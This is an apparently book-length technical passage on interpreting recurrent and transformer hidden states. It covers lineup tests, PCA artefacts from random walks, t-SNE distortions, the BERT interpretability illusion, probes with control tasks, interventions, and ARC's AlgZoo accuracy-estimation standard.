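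Picking out the real plot is stronger evidence when there are more decoys. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) open a paper on the method with six maps, one showing real cancer deaths and five simulated without any spatial pattern, and tell readers that spotting the real map is formal statistical evidence. One reader's correct choice is weak evidence, because a guess would be right one time in six. Two readers guessing independently would both be right one time in 36.

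A related exercise, called the Rorschach, shows the viewer only decoys. People who haven't looked at much random data tend to underestimate how much structure it appears to have, and the exercise lets them see this before they judge the real plot.

Lineups are especially useful when an algorithm has searched for the most striking view. Course slides from CUSO (2015), a network of Swiss universities, plot 48 wasps of four types, with 40 measurements per wasp, in the two-dimensional view that best separates the types. The types separate, but this is expected with nearly as many measurements as wasps. R-bloggers' *Carl Morris Symposium on Large-Scale Data Inference (2/3)* (2012) describes a lineup of views chosen in the same way by an algorithm. The groups were well separated in the real plot, but they were even better separated in many of the decoys.

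It is easy to make the same mistake with hidden states. If a researcher tosses a coin to label each of 500 hidden states "singular" or "plural", and each state has 650 coordinates, some direction will almost always separate the two labels perfectly. PCA is safer in this respect because it doesn't use the labels.

For a plot of hidden states, the difficult part is making the decoys. For example, a plot might colour a text by the activation of a unit that supposedly tracks quotations. To make a decoy, the researcher could record all the units over a long text and shift the recordings by the same several thousand tokens, so that each word gets the activations from a different place. This preserves how often each unit is on, how long it stays on and how the units vary together, and breaks only their connection with the words. If the researcher originally picked the best of 650 units, they have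 to run the same search on each decoy, so that every panel shows the best unit from its own set. All the panels should then colour a new passage that was not used in the search.

That lineup would show whether the unit is related to the text at all. It wouldn't distinguish a quotation cell from a cell that responds to "I" and "you", because both would stand out against activations from the wrong place. The decoys have to represent the specific alternative the researcher wants to rule out.

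Such a lineup would suit Elman's paths for "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase", which may differ because of the words and not their number. The decoys could compare two nouns of the same number, such as "boy who boys chase" with "girl who boys chase", using various middle words to get enough panels. The paths would have to stop before the main verb, because "chases" and "chase" would reveal which panel compares singular with plural. If viewers couldn't pick out that panel, the gap between its paths would be no evidence that the network stores number.

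### Smooth curves from random walks

PCA can turn pure noise into a smooth, orderly curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens when the points are the successive positions of a random walk,

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

where each step $\xi_t$ is random and independent of the previous ones. For a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the share of the variance along the $k$-th principal component is

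$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component therefore holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%, although the walk has no preferred direction. The position along component $k$ after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The walk moves steadily from one end to the other along the first component, and goes out and comes back along the second. A plot of one against the other is a parabola because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves almost exactly.

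A PCA plot of hidden states can show a parabola because positions close together in time are also close together in space, while distant ones have had time to drift apart. The slowest movements cover the most distance, so PCA puts them in the first components. The small, irregular steps end up in later components, which are usually not plotted. A researcher could easily mistake the turn in the middle of the parabola for the point where the network switches from one stage of processing to another.

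Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein were interested in plots of a network's weights during training, and they tested their theory on those and not on hidden states. The paths of an image-recognition network's weights did look much like a random walk, with an extra drift along the first component. But they also analysed a walk with a pull back towards the origin,

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

which resembles an LSTM cell state with a constant forget gate of $1-\alpha$ and random input. Such a walk behaves like a free one for roughly $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps. With a forget gate of 0.99 that is about 50 tokens, and with 0.9 about five. In their own plots of 1,000 steps, the curves were nearly perfect at $\alpha = 0.0001$ and unrecognisable at $\alpha = 0.1$. The artefact is therefore most likely in networks with long memories, which are the ones that a researcher interested in long-distance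 structure will want to plot.

Similar curves appear whenever points have an order and neighbours are more alike than distant points. The counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one example. Its 150 average vectors had 95% of their variance in six directions, and a long random walk would have about 91% in its first six. The twisting shape and the small number of directions therefore show little beyond the fact that the model's vectors change gradually with the count. Gurnee and colleagues' interventions are better evidence than either of these features.

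The line attractors in the sentiment classifiers are harder to dismiss in this way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues pooled the states from 1,000 reviews, so the components couldn't just reflect the path of a single review. The states of an untrained network also occupied more dimensions than the trained networks' states.

One way to check a curved trajectory is to shuffle the differences between successive hidden states, add them up again and run PCA on the resulting path. The shuffled path has the same steps and the same start and end. If it gives the same curve, the shape is no evidence about how the network processed the text. Another check is to compute the principal components from one set of sentences and use them to plot hidden states from other sentences. Two directions fixed in advance would on average hold only 0.3% of the variance of a new random walk in 650 dimensions, if the walk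 was equally likely to move in every direction. A structure that the network uses should still appear in the new plot.

### Distances in t-SNE maps

Researchers also flatten hidden states with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together and gives up on preserving distances in general. For each hidden state $h_i$, it turns the distances to the other states into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp\!\left(-\lVert h_i-h_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

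It averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points to get a single value $p_{ij}$ for each pair. On the two-dimensional map, where the points have positions $y_i$, it defines a similar quantity

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

and moves the points to minimise $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$.

The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, which is also called perplexity, but here it is a setting and not a measure of a language model's loss. A dense group of states gets small widths and a loose group gets large ones, so the two can look equally large on the map. The size of a cluster therefore doesn't show how much its states vary.

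The distances between clusters are unreliable too. The sum weights each pair by $p_{ij}$, so it grows a lot if the map places two close neighbours far apart, but pairs that are far apart in the full space have almost no weight. Two clusters on opposite sides of the map may be no further apart in the full space than two adjacent ones. With few neighbours, t-SNE can also split random points into clumps. Different starting positions can give different maps of the same states.

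This distortion matters most for trajectories, because interpreting them depends on how far the state moves. If a line jumps across a t-SNE map at a closing bracket, the hidden state may have changed less there than at the previous word. A researcher should at least show the true distances beside the map, as the 2021 system for text classifiers did, and repeat the map with other settings and starting positions. The researcher should then confirm any apparent pattern in the original coordinates.

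### Units that change meaning with the corpus

A pattern that survives these checks may still be limited to one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this when interpreting single units of BERT, a transformer that turns a whole sentence into vectors. They took the 768-unit final-layer vector at the marker BERT adds to the start of each sentence and listed the sentences that activated a unit most strongly.

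The top sentences for unit 221 were questions about the meaning of songs when the corpus was Quora questions. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and gave a historical event, and in novels, they described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Each list looked coherent, so a researcher with only one of the three corpora would have had no reason to doubt the pattern.

To find out how common this was, the team used about 625,000 sentences from four corpora, two of them from Wikipedia. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern they found. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the team had selected them by BERT's activations or at random.

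| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a single unit | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for units, so a coherent list of sentences is no evidence that a unit is special. On average, a unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

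Bolukbasi and colleagues explain most of this by the arrangement of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from a few neighbourhoods and resemble each other. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the same direction leads to different neighbourhoods in different corpora. They first saw these regions in a plot made with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE. They then confirmed them with a classifier that used the full vectors to tell the corpora apart with high accuracy.

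Unusual sentences contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the team removed them. The results also depended on the annotators' habits. One reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. The team sorted the sentences into five bands by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of the combinations of unit and word showed a steady trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce, but it means that most trends found in a single corpus did not hold in all four.

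BERT isn't recurrent, and these vectors describe whole sentences, so the percentages don't apply to an LSTM that reads characters. The reasons behind the percentages probably still apply, because similar contexts also give similar states in an LSTM. Karpathy and colleagues showed their quotation cell on *War and Peace*, and Strobelt and colleagues found their noun phrases in the *Wall Street Journal*. A quotation in a novel is nearly always speech, whereas in a newspaper it may be a title or a single disputed word. If the quotation cell tracks quotation marks, it should respond to all three uses.

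*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of units that promote one particular next word, responds to the illusion by arguing that such units should behave more consistently than the ones Bolukbasi and colleagues examined. It adds that its text came from many smaller datasets, with at least two represented among each unit's top examples, but concedes that a unit might still reach its highest activation in only one kind of text. Two datasets are a weak safeguard, since revealing all three meanings of unit 221 would have required three.

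### Simplified models that fail on deeper nesting

Every two-dimensional plot replaces the hidden state with a simpler version, which researchers usually judge by how much variance it keeps or how often it gives the same predictions as the full state. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simpler version that works on familiar data also works on new structures.

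Researchers trained small two-layer transformers on strings of matching brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening brackets. The models were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

To close a bracket correctly, the second layer has to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys that control this attention, using a method closely related to PCA, and ran the model with the simplified versions. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket arrangements from training. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still correct.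 Replacing each query and key with the centre of its cluster had a similar effect.

The simplified versions kept coarse information but lost finer detail. In the plots, one component separated brackets at odd and even depths, and the original model's mistakes often involved attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. An eight-dimensional version made the same kind of mistake at familiar depths, so it seemed to explain the model's errors. But at depths 11 and 12, it failed on cases that the original handled correctly. In the training data, the hidden states varied too little along the directions that mattered at these depths for the simplification to keep them.

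A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the altered model matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Someone who inferred the rule "attend to the latest open bracket" from the attention pattern would have overestimated how well the original model generalised.

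They found similar gaps in larger character-level transformers trained on Java functions. Simplified attention matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. In one case, simplifying a single attention head left 75% of the predictions for repeated names unchanged in Java and only 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because other features of human-written code also help predict which bracket comes next.

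Friedman and colleagues studied transformers and simplified one part of them at a time. Still, their clustering works much like DeepSeer's diagrams of recurrent networks, so their results support the doubt that those diagrams would stay accurate on deeply nested brackets.

Computing the components or clusters from more varied data may help, but Friedman and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, because a feature can matter for generalisation and still account for little of the variance. The more reliable check is to run the simplified model on structures that the original never saw in training. Strobelt and colleagues trained their LSTM on brackets nested at most four levels deep, so its test strings would have five or six levels. If the units that seemed to track depth are the whole mechanism, a model reduced to those units should succeed and fail on the same strings as the full network.

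## Testing a hypothesis with probes and interventions

A plot can suggest what a hidden state stores, and testing that suggestion takes five steps. Suppose a network reads strings of brackets, and a plot of one of its units looks like a count of the open brackets.

1. Name the variable that the hidden state supposedly holds, here the number of open brackets.
2. Work out its value after every token. For `(()`, the values are 1, 2 and 1.
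3. Train a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to read these values from the hidden states, and score it on new strings.
4. Change the hidden state after `(()` so that it stands for two open brackets instead of one.
5. Compare the network's new predictions with the forecast. It should now expect the string to end after two more closing brackets instead of one.

Because the second step gives a value for every token, a wrong hypothesis has many chances to fail.

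### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017; journal version 2018), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema carried out the first three steps on networks that do arithmetic. The networks read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) one symbol at a time and gave the answer at the end. The vocabulary was the whole numbers from −10 to 10, the plus and minus signs, and the two brackets, and every operation had brackets around it. The task has long-distance structure because a minus sign can apply to a bracketed expression of any length.

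Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 plain RNNs and 20 GRUs, each with 15 units, on expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers. They tested the networks on expressions with up to nine numbers, or 33 symbols. Three of the plain RNNs learned nothing about the structure, and it was unclear how much the others had learned. Most of the GRUs generalized well to the new lengths, and their error rose slowly as expressions got longer. The best GRU was chosen for analysis.

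They considered two strategies that the GRU might follow. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the total so far and the sign in front of the bracket, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it combines the two totals. The cumulative strategy keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, depending on whether its current mode is "add" or "subtract". A minus sign flips the mode, and a closing bracket restores the mode that applied when the bracket opened.

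| Symbol read | Recursive: current total | Recursive: totals set aside | Cumulative: running answer | Cumulative: mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | add |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | add |
| − | 5 | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | subtract |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | subtract |
| − | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | add |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | add |
| ) | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
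| + | −1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | 0 | −1 | subtract |
| ) | −1 | none | −1 | add |

Both strategies give −1, so the network's answer can't show which one it follows. But their intermediate values differ. After the 3, the recursive total is −1 and the running answer is 6.

Both strategies also require storing earlier signs. The expressions (8 − ((5 − 7) − 2)) and (8 + ((5 − 7) − 2)) differ only in their first sign, but the cumulative strategy has to add the 2 in the first and subtract it in the second. The recursive strategy also requires storing earlier totals.

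### What the activation plots left open

Hupkes and colleagues first tried the same kinds of plot as Karpathy and colleagues. They coloured all 15 units of the GRU over three expressions and printed the cumulative mode alongside. Units 1 and 12 changed sharply whenever the mode went from "add" to "subtract", but the output weights showed that unit 12 hardly affected the answer. Unit 10 might have marked the stretch that a minus sign applied to. The last unit seemed to react to minus signs, though it apparently did other things too.

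A unit that changes at a minus sign fits either strategy, since the recursive one also has to switch from adding to subtracting. The two differ at the second minus sign in the table, where the cumulative mode goes back to "add" while the recursive strategy switches to subtracting. To tell the strategies apart from plots, someone would have to find many places like this and judge each by eye.

A plot of how often each gate was nearly open or nearly shut showed that some units held their values for long periods, but it didn't show what those values meant.

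### Reading the running answer with a probe

Hupkes and colleagues trained three probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers. One predicts the recursive total after every symbol, another predicts the running answer, and the third predicts the mode. All three are linear, because a probe should read out a value that the network has already computed, not do the arithmetic itself.

On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probe's readings correlated at 0.95 with the running answer and 0.52 with the recursive total, which means they shared about 90% and 27% of their variation with each, respectively. The mode probe was 98% to 100% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% on those with nine.

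The 0.52 correlation with the recursive total isn't much evidence that the GRU was also partly recursive. The recursive and cumulative totals are often equal, as they are at five of the 13 symbols in the table, so a purely cumulative network would also show some correlation with the recursive total.

The cumulative strategy didn't fit perfectly. Its running answer changes only when a number arrives, whereas the probe's reading drifted at every symbol. Hupkes and colleagues take this to mean that the GRU integrates information more gradually than the strategy does.

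A second mismatch, which is harder to explain, is that the probes for the cumulative strategy did very well on left-branching expressions such as (((1 − 2) − 3) − 4) and poorly on right-branching ones such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). If anything, the strategy should make right-branching expressions easier, because no number follows a closing bracket in them, so there is never an earlier mode to restore. The GRU's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions.

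A cruder rule, ignoring the brackets and applying the most recent sign to each number, would produce this pattern. It gives the right answer for every left-branching expression, but gives −8 instead of −2 for (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). The GRU can't be using only this rule, or it would have failed on short expressions with brackets in the middle. It may still use the rule when the nesting is deep. Hupkes and colleagues compared two strategies, and the one that fit better may still mispredict the GRU's behavior in some cases where a third would predict it correctly.

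### Control tasks

A high score may also mean that the probe itself has learned the task. If the hidden state still identifies every word the network has read, a powerful enough probe with enough training examples can compute almost anything from it. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A word keeps its label in every sentence, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its score on the real task minus its score on this control task.

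They tested this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech, and the control task used the same 45 labels.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

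The 1,000-unit probe could memorise a random label for nearly every word, so its score for real parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off units during training, but it didn't reliably make probes more selective. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a made-up rule.

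Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about where a model stores something. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can do well by remembering each word's usual part of speech.

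Other researchers accept the need for a control but object to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while the control task gives it one label everywhere. The best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task looks little like natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but this contradicted the study's other tests. The paper questions whether random labels rule out help from the model's own representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorise labels then requires more bits, even if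 its final accuracy is high.

The recursive probe was a better control for the arithmetic networks than a random label for each word, which would have been a poor control with a vocabulary of only 25 words. The recursive probe used the same hidden states as the cumulative probe and was as simple, but it did much worse, so a linear probe couldn't extract just any arithmetic total from this GRU.

### Changing the state

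Control tasks don't test whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Elman's network, for example, kept distinctions that its task didn't require. To find out what the network uses, the researcher has to change the hidden state and run the network from the changed state.

With a linear probe, the change is easy to calculate. If the probe reads the variable as $\hat v = w^\top h + b$, the smallest change that moves the reading to a new value $v'$ is

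$$h' = h + \frac{v'-\hat v}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

In the arithmetic example, such a change should have opposite effects under the two strategies. Suppose we intervene just after the 3. Under the cumulative strategy, raising the running answer from 6 to 9 should raise the final answer from −1 to 2. Under the recursive strategy, raising the current total from −1 to 2 should lower the final answer from −1 to −4, because the GRU still has to subtract the whole bracket from 5. Hupkes and colleagues report no such intervention, so their evidence that the GRU relies on a running answer is indirect.

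The GRU's output is a weighted sum of its units, so changing them just before the output could alter the answer regardless of the strategy that produced it. A change made after the 3, with five symbols still to read, has to persist through five updates and end up with the right sign and size.

The researcher should also make changes of the same size in random directions. If those alter the answer just as much, the effect isn't due to the supposed variable. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the probe's direction $w$, though good for prediction, may mix the variable with others that usually vary alongside it. Moving along $w$ can then produce a hidden state that no real text would produce, and the network's response to it may be misleading. Interventions have nevertheless worked on agreement errors in LSTMs and on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model.

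### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) went through all five steps, and two of their hypotheses failed. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30. Each GRU read the sequence and a start marker, then wrote the sequence out, receiving each symbol it wrote as its next input. The hidden state therefore had to hold the whole sequence before the GRU started writing. The GRUs repeated between 95% and 100% of new sequences without error.

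The researchers first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the hidden state. They kept the GRU's weights fixed and trained a rotation of the hidden state, together with a rule that assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They tested the guess by swapping coordinates between two sequences' hidden states. Suppose the target is "b d a c". One sequence has "d" and "c" in second and fourth place and random symbols elsewhere, while another has "b" and "a" in first and third place. If the guess was right, copying the coordinates for the first and third positions from the second sequence's state into the first's should make the GRU write "b d a c".

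The second hypothesis was that the GRU stored pairs of neighbouring symbols. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, since after producing "d" it could look up the pair "d a" and produce "a" next. The table gives the share of sequences that matched the prediction exactly, averaged over five training runs. The last row is for a third hypothesis.

| Intervention accuracy (%) | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
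|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

For the two smallest sizes, the first two guesses failed almost completely. The method might have been at fault, so the researchers also trained 64-unit GRUs that didn't receive their own output as input while generating. In those, the intervention on pairs worked 95% of the time, so the method could find such directions in a network this small.

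The third guess came from a plot Csordás and colleagues made of GRU update gates. In a 1,024-unit GRU, gates closed abruptly at different positions, each freezing part of the state while a particular symbol was in it. In a 64-unit GRU, all the gates closed gradually and together, which would give each new symbol less weight in the state than the one before. Perhaps this GRU stored every symbol in the same directions and marked each symbol's position by the size of its representation.

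In a toy version that the researchers built, each symbol enters with 0.4 times the weight of the previous one. After "b a c", the state is

$$h = e_b + 0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_c$$

where $e_b$ is the vector for "b", and so on. All the later symbols together weigh at most $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots \approx 0.67$, so "b" dominates and the network writes it. It then receives "b" as input and subtracts it, which leaves "a" as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. The toy network learned the task perfectly in all five runs.

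To test this account on the real GRUs, they replaced the symbol at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$$

The scale $s_j$ depends only on the position and can shrink exponentially along the sequence. With 64 units, this intervention worked 87% of the time. When the researchers fixed the scale's exponential and linear terms so that the scale could no longer shrink exponentially, the intervention worked 21% of the time.

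A linear probe trained to read the whole sequence from the GRU's 64-unit state got 1% of sequences right, and a nonlinear probe got 4%. A probe that decoded one symbol at a time, removing each from the state before decoding the next, got 97%. A low score shows only that a particular kind of probe can't read the information. Someone who had tried only the usual linear and nonlinear probes might have wrongly concluded that the state didn't contain the sequence, even though the GRU went on to repeat it.

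A plot would not have been much better. With the toy network's factor of 0.4, the fifth symbol moves the state only about 2.6% as far as the first, so two sequences that differ only in their fifth symbol would land on almost the same point.

The magnitude intervention also worked on the largest GRUs, which do have separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues think this is because those GRUs also close their gates in order, so units with different rates of shrinkage can imitate the sharp closing well enough. A successful intervention therefore doesn't establish which mechanism a GRU uses. The evidence that the small GRUs use magnitudes is that the other two interventions failed on them and this one succeeded.

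Storage by magnitude suits sequences that the network recalls in order or in reverse, but not ones where it has to retrieve an item from any position. Matching several kinds of bracket requires recalling the open brackets in reverse order. Csordás and colleagues didn't train on brackets, but a small network could in principle store them by magnitude. A linear probe for the kind of bracket at each depth might then miss them. It isn't clear that networks trained on real text do anything similar.

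### How complete an explanation can be

Even the best account of the 64-unit GRUs failed on 13% of the interventions. It's hard to say whether that is good enough without a standard for explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a very demanding standard in *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of tiny trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters.

The networks that ARC has studied most read a sequence of random numbers and give the position of the second largest. Each one is a plain recurrent network that sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

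$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t + W_{hi}x_t)$$

After the last number, it computes one score per position from the hidden state and picks the highest.

For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples. The estimate should be at least as precise as one obtained by sampling with the same amount of computation. This is difficult because sampling is already precise. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, testing 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's stricter measure counts the surprises that an explanation leaves or relies on, in bits. A yes-or-no check of the weights counts as one bit if both answers were equally likely. ARC considers the network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights.

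The smallest network in ARC's walkthrough has two units and 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to point to the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which the final hidden state is

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)\big)$$

One unit is positive when the second number is larger, and the other is positive when the first number is larger. With the inputs 3 and 1, the state is (0, 2), and the output weights then give a higher score to the second position, where the 1 is.

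The trained network does nearly the same. The difference between its two scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with different coefficients in six regions of the plane. In four of these, the signs and sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the answer is exactly right only if $a_0 = a_1$, and training made them equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$. The network's dividing line is therefore slightly tilted, and it is wrong for the pairs of numbers that fall between that line and the correct one. That is a fraction of about

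$$\frac{1}{2\pi\times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to get that close. The explanation costs about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers this network fully understood.

Checking region by region becomes impractical for longer sequences, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. The next network has 32 parameters and processes sequences of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. For this network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC's estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, and ARC says that it understands this network more or less fully.

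The 432-parameter network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can explain some of its units well. Units 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 becomes the sum of their previous values, and unit 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. On the inputs 1, 3, 2, the pair goes from (0, 1) to (1, 2) to (3, 0), with sums of 1, 3 and 3. Units 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Units 1 and 6 compare the latest number with the largest so far when one particular earlier number is left out. This is useful because the second largest number is the largest one left after removing the maximum.

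ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. Apart from the five readable units, most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to those in its own design. The descriptions of individual units are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors add up. ARC still can't estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does, though someone who saw only the five readable units might think the network was nearly solved.

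Two readers took up the problem in the comments on ARC's post. One described units 1, 6, 7 and 8 in terms of the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. This description accounted for 99.2% of the variation in what those units receive from the previous state, but the reader hadn't yet looked at ten of the others. The other reader, Martin Keane, found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and that the output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position. When asked whether he could use this to estimate the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them, he replied that he was getting close.

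ARC's standard is a good guard against explanations that only sound complete, but many questions require less. We can find out whether a network uses a running answer without predicting its accuracy to a fraction of a percent. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) only partially explain a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but they identify the parts of its hidden state that represent its plan for each square. An accurate estimate also needn't be something a person can follow, and ARC itself says that its approach may not count as interpretability.

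ARC's later paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives an estimation method for a different kind of network, wide feed-forward networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method outperformed sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method depends on the weights being random, and ARC describes trained networks as the next, much harder step.

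ARC then opened a contest to improve on it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first main phase began on 18 June with networks of 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up. That phase had closed by 18 August, according to jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026). The contest uses only untrained feed-forward networks, so even a winning entry would not explain the 432-parameter network. In its announcement, ARC still describes this kind of estimate as challenging for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

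## Counting and bracket matching

Researchers often study long-distance structure in artificial languages, in which they know the right prediction after every symbol and can control the distance. For example, a program can generate a thousand opening brackets in a row, which no natural text contains.

### What each language requires

The simplest of these languages is $a^nb^n$. Its strings contain some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, as in `aaabbb`. Nobody can predict when the a's will stop, but after the first b, every symbol is predictable, including the end of the string.

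| Language | Example | What the network has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | `aaabbb` | How many a's still need a b, and whether the b's have begun |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | `aabbcc` | Two counts, one for the b's and one for the c's |
| Brackets of one kind | `(()())` | How many brackets are open |
| Brackets of several kinds | `([]())` | Which brackets are open, in order |

Dyck-$k$ is the set of balanced strings with $k$ kinds of bracket. For Dyck-1, a network only needs to count the open brackets, and a count up to ten fits into four bits. With two kinds of bracket, ten open brackets can form $2^{10}$ different sequences, so the network needs ten bits. In general, a sequence of $m$ open brackets of $k$ kinds takes $m\log_2 k$ bits.

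### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU can't

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the update equations to work out which designs can count without limit at finite precision. An LSTM cell's new value is $f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$. If the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are both 1, and the candidate $g_t$ is +1 at every a and −1 at every b, the cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. In theory the gates never quite reach 1, but large weights bring them close enough that the computer rounds them to 1. Small changes to such weights don't change the rounded values, which should make the solution fairly easy to find and keep.

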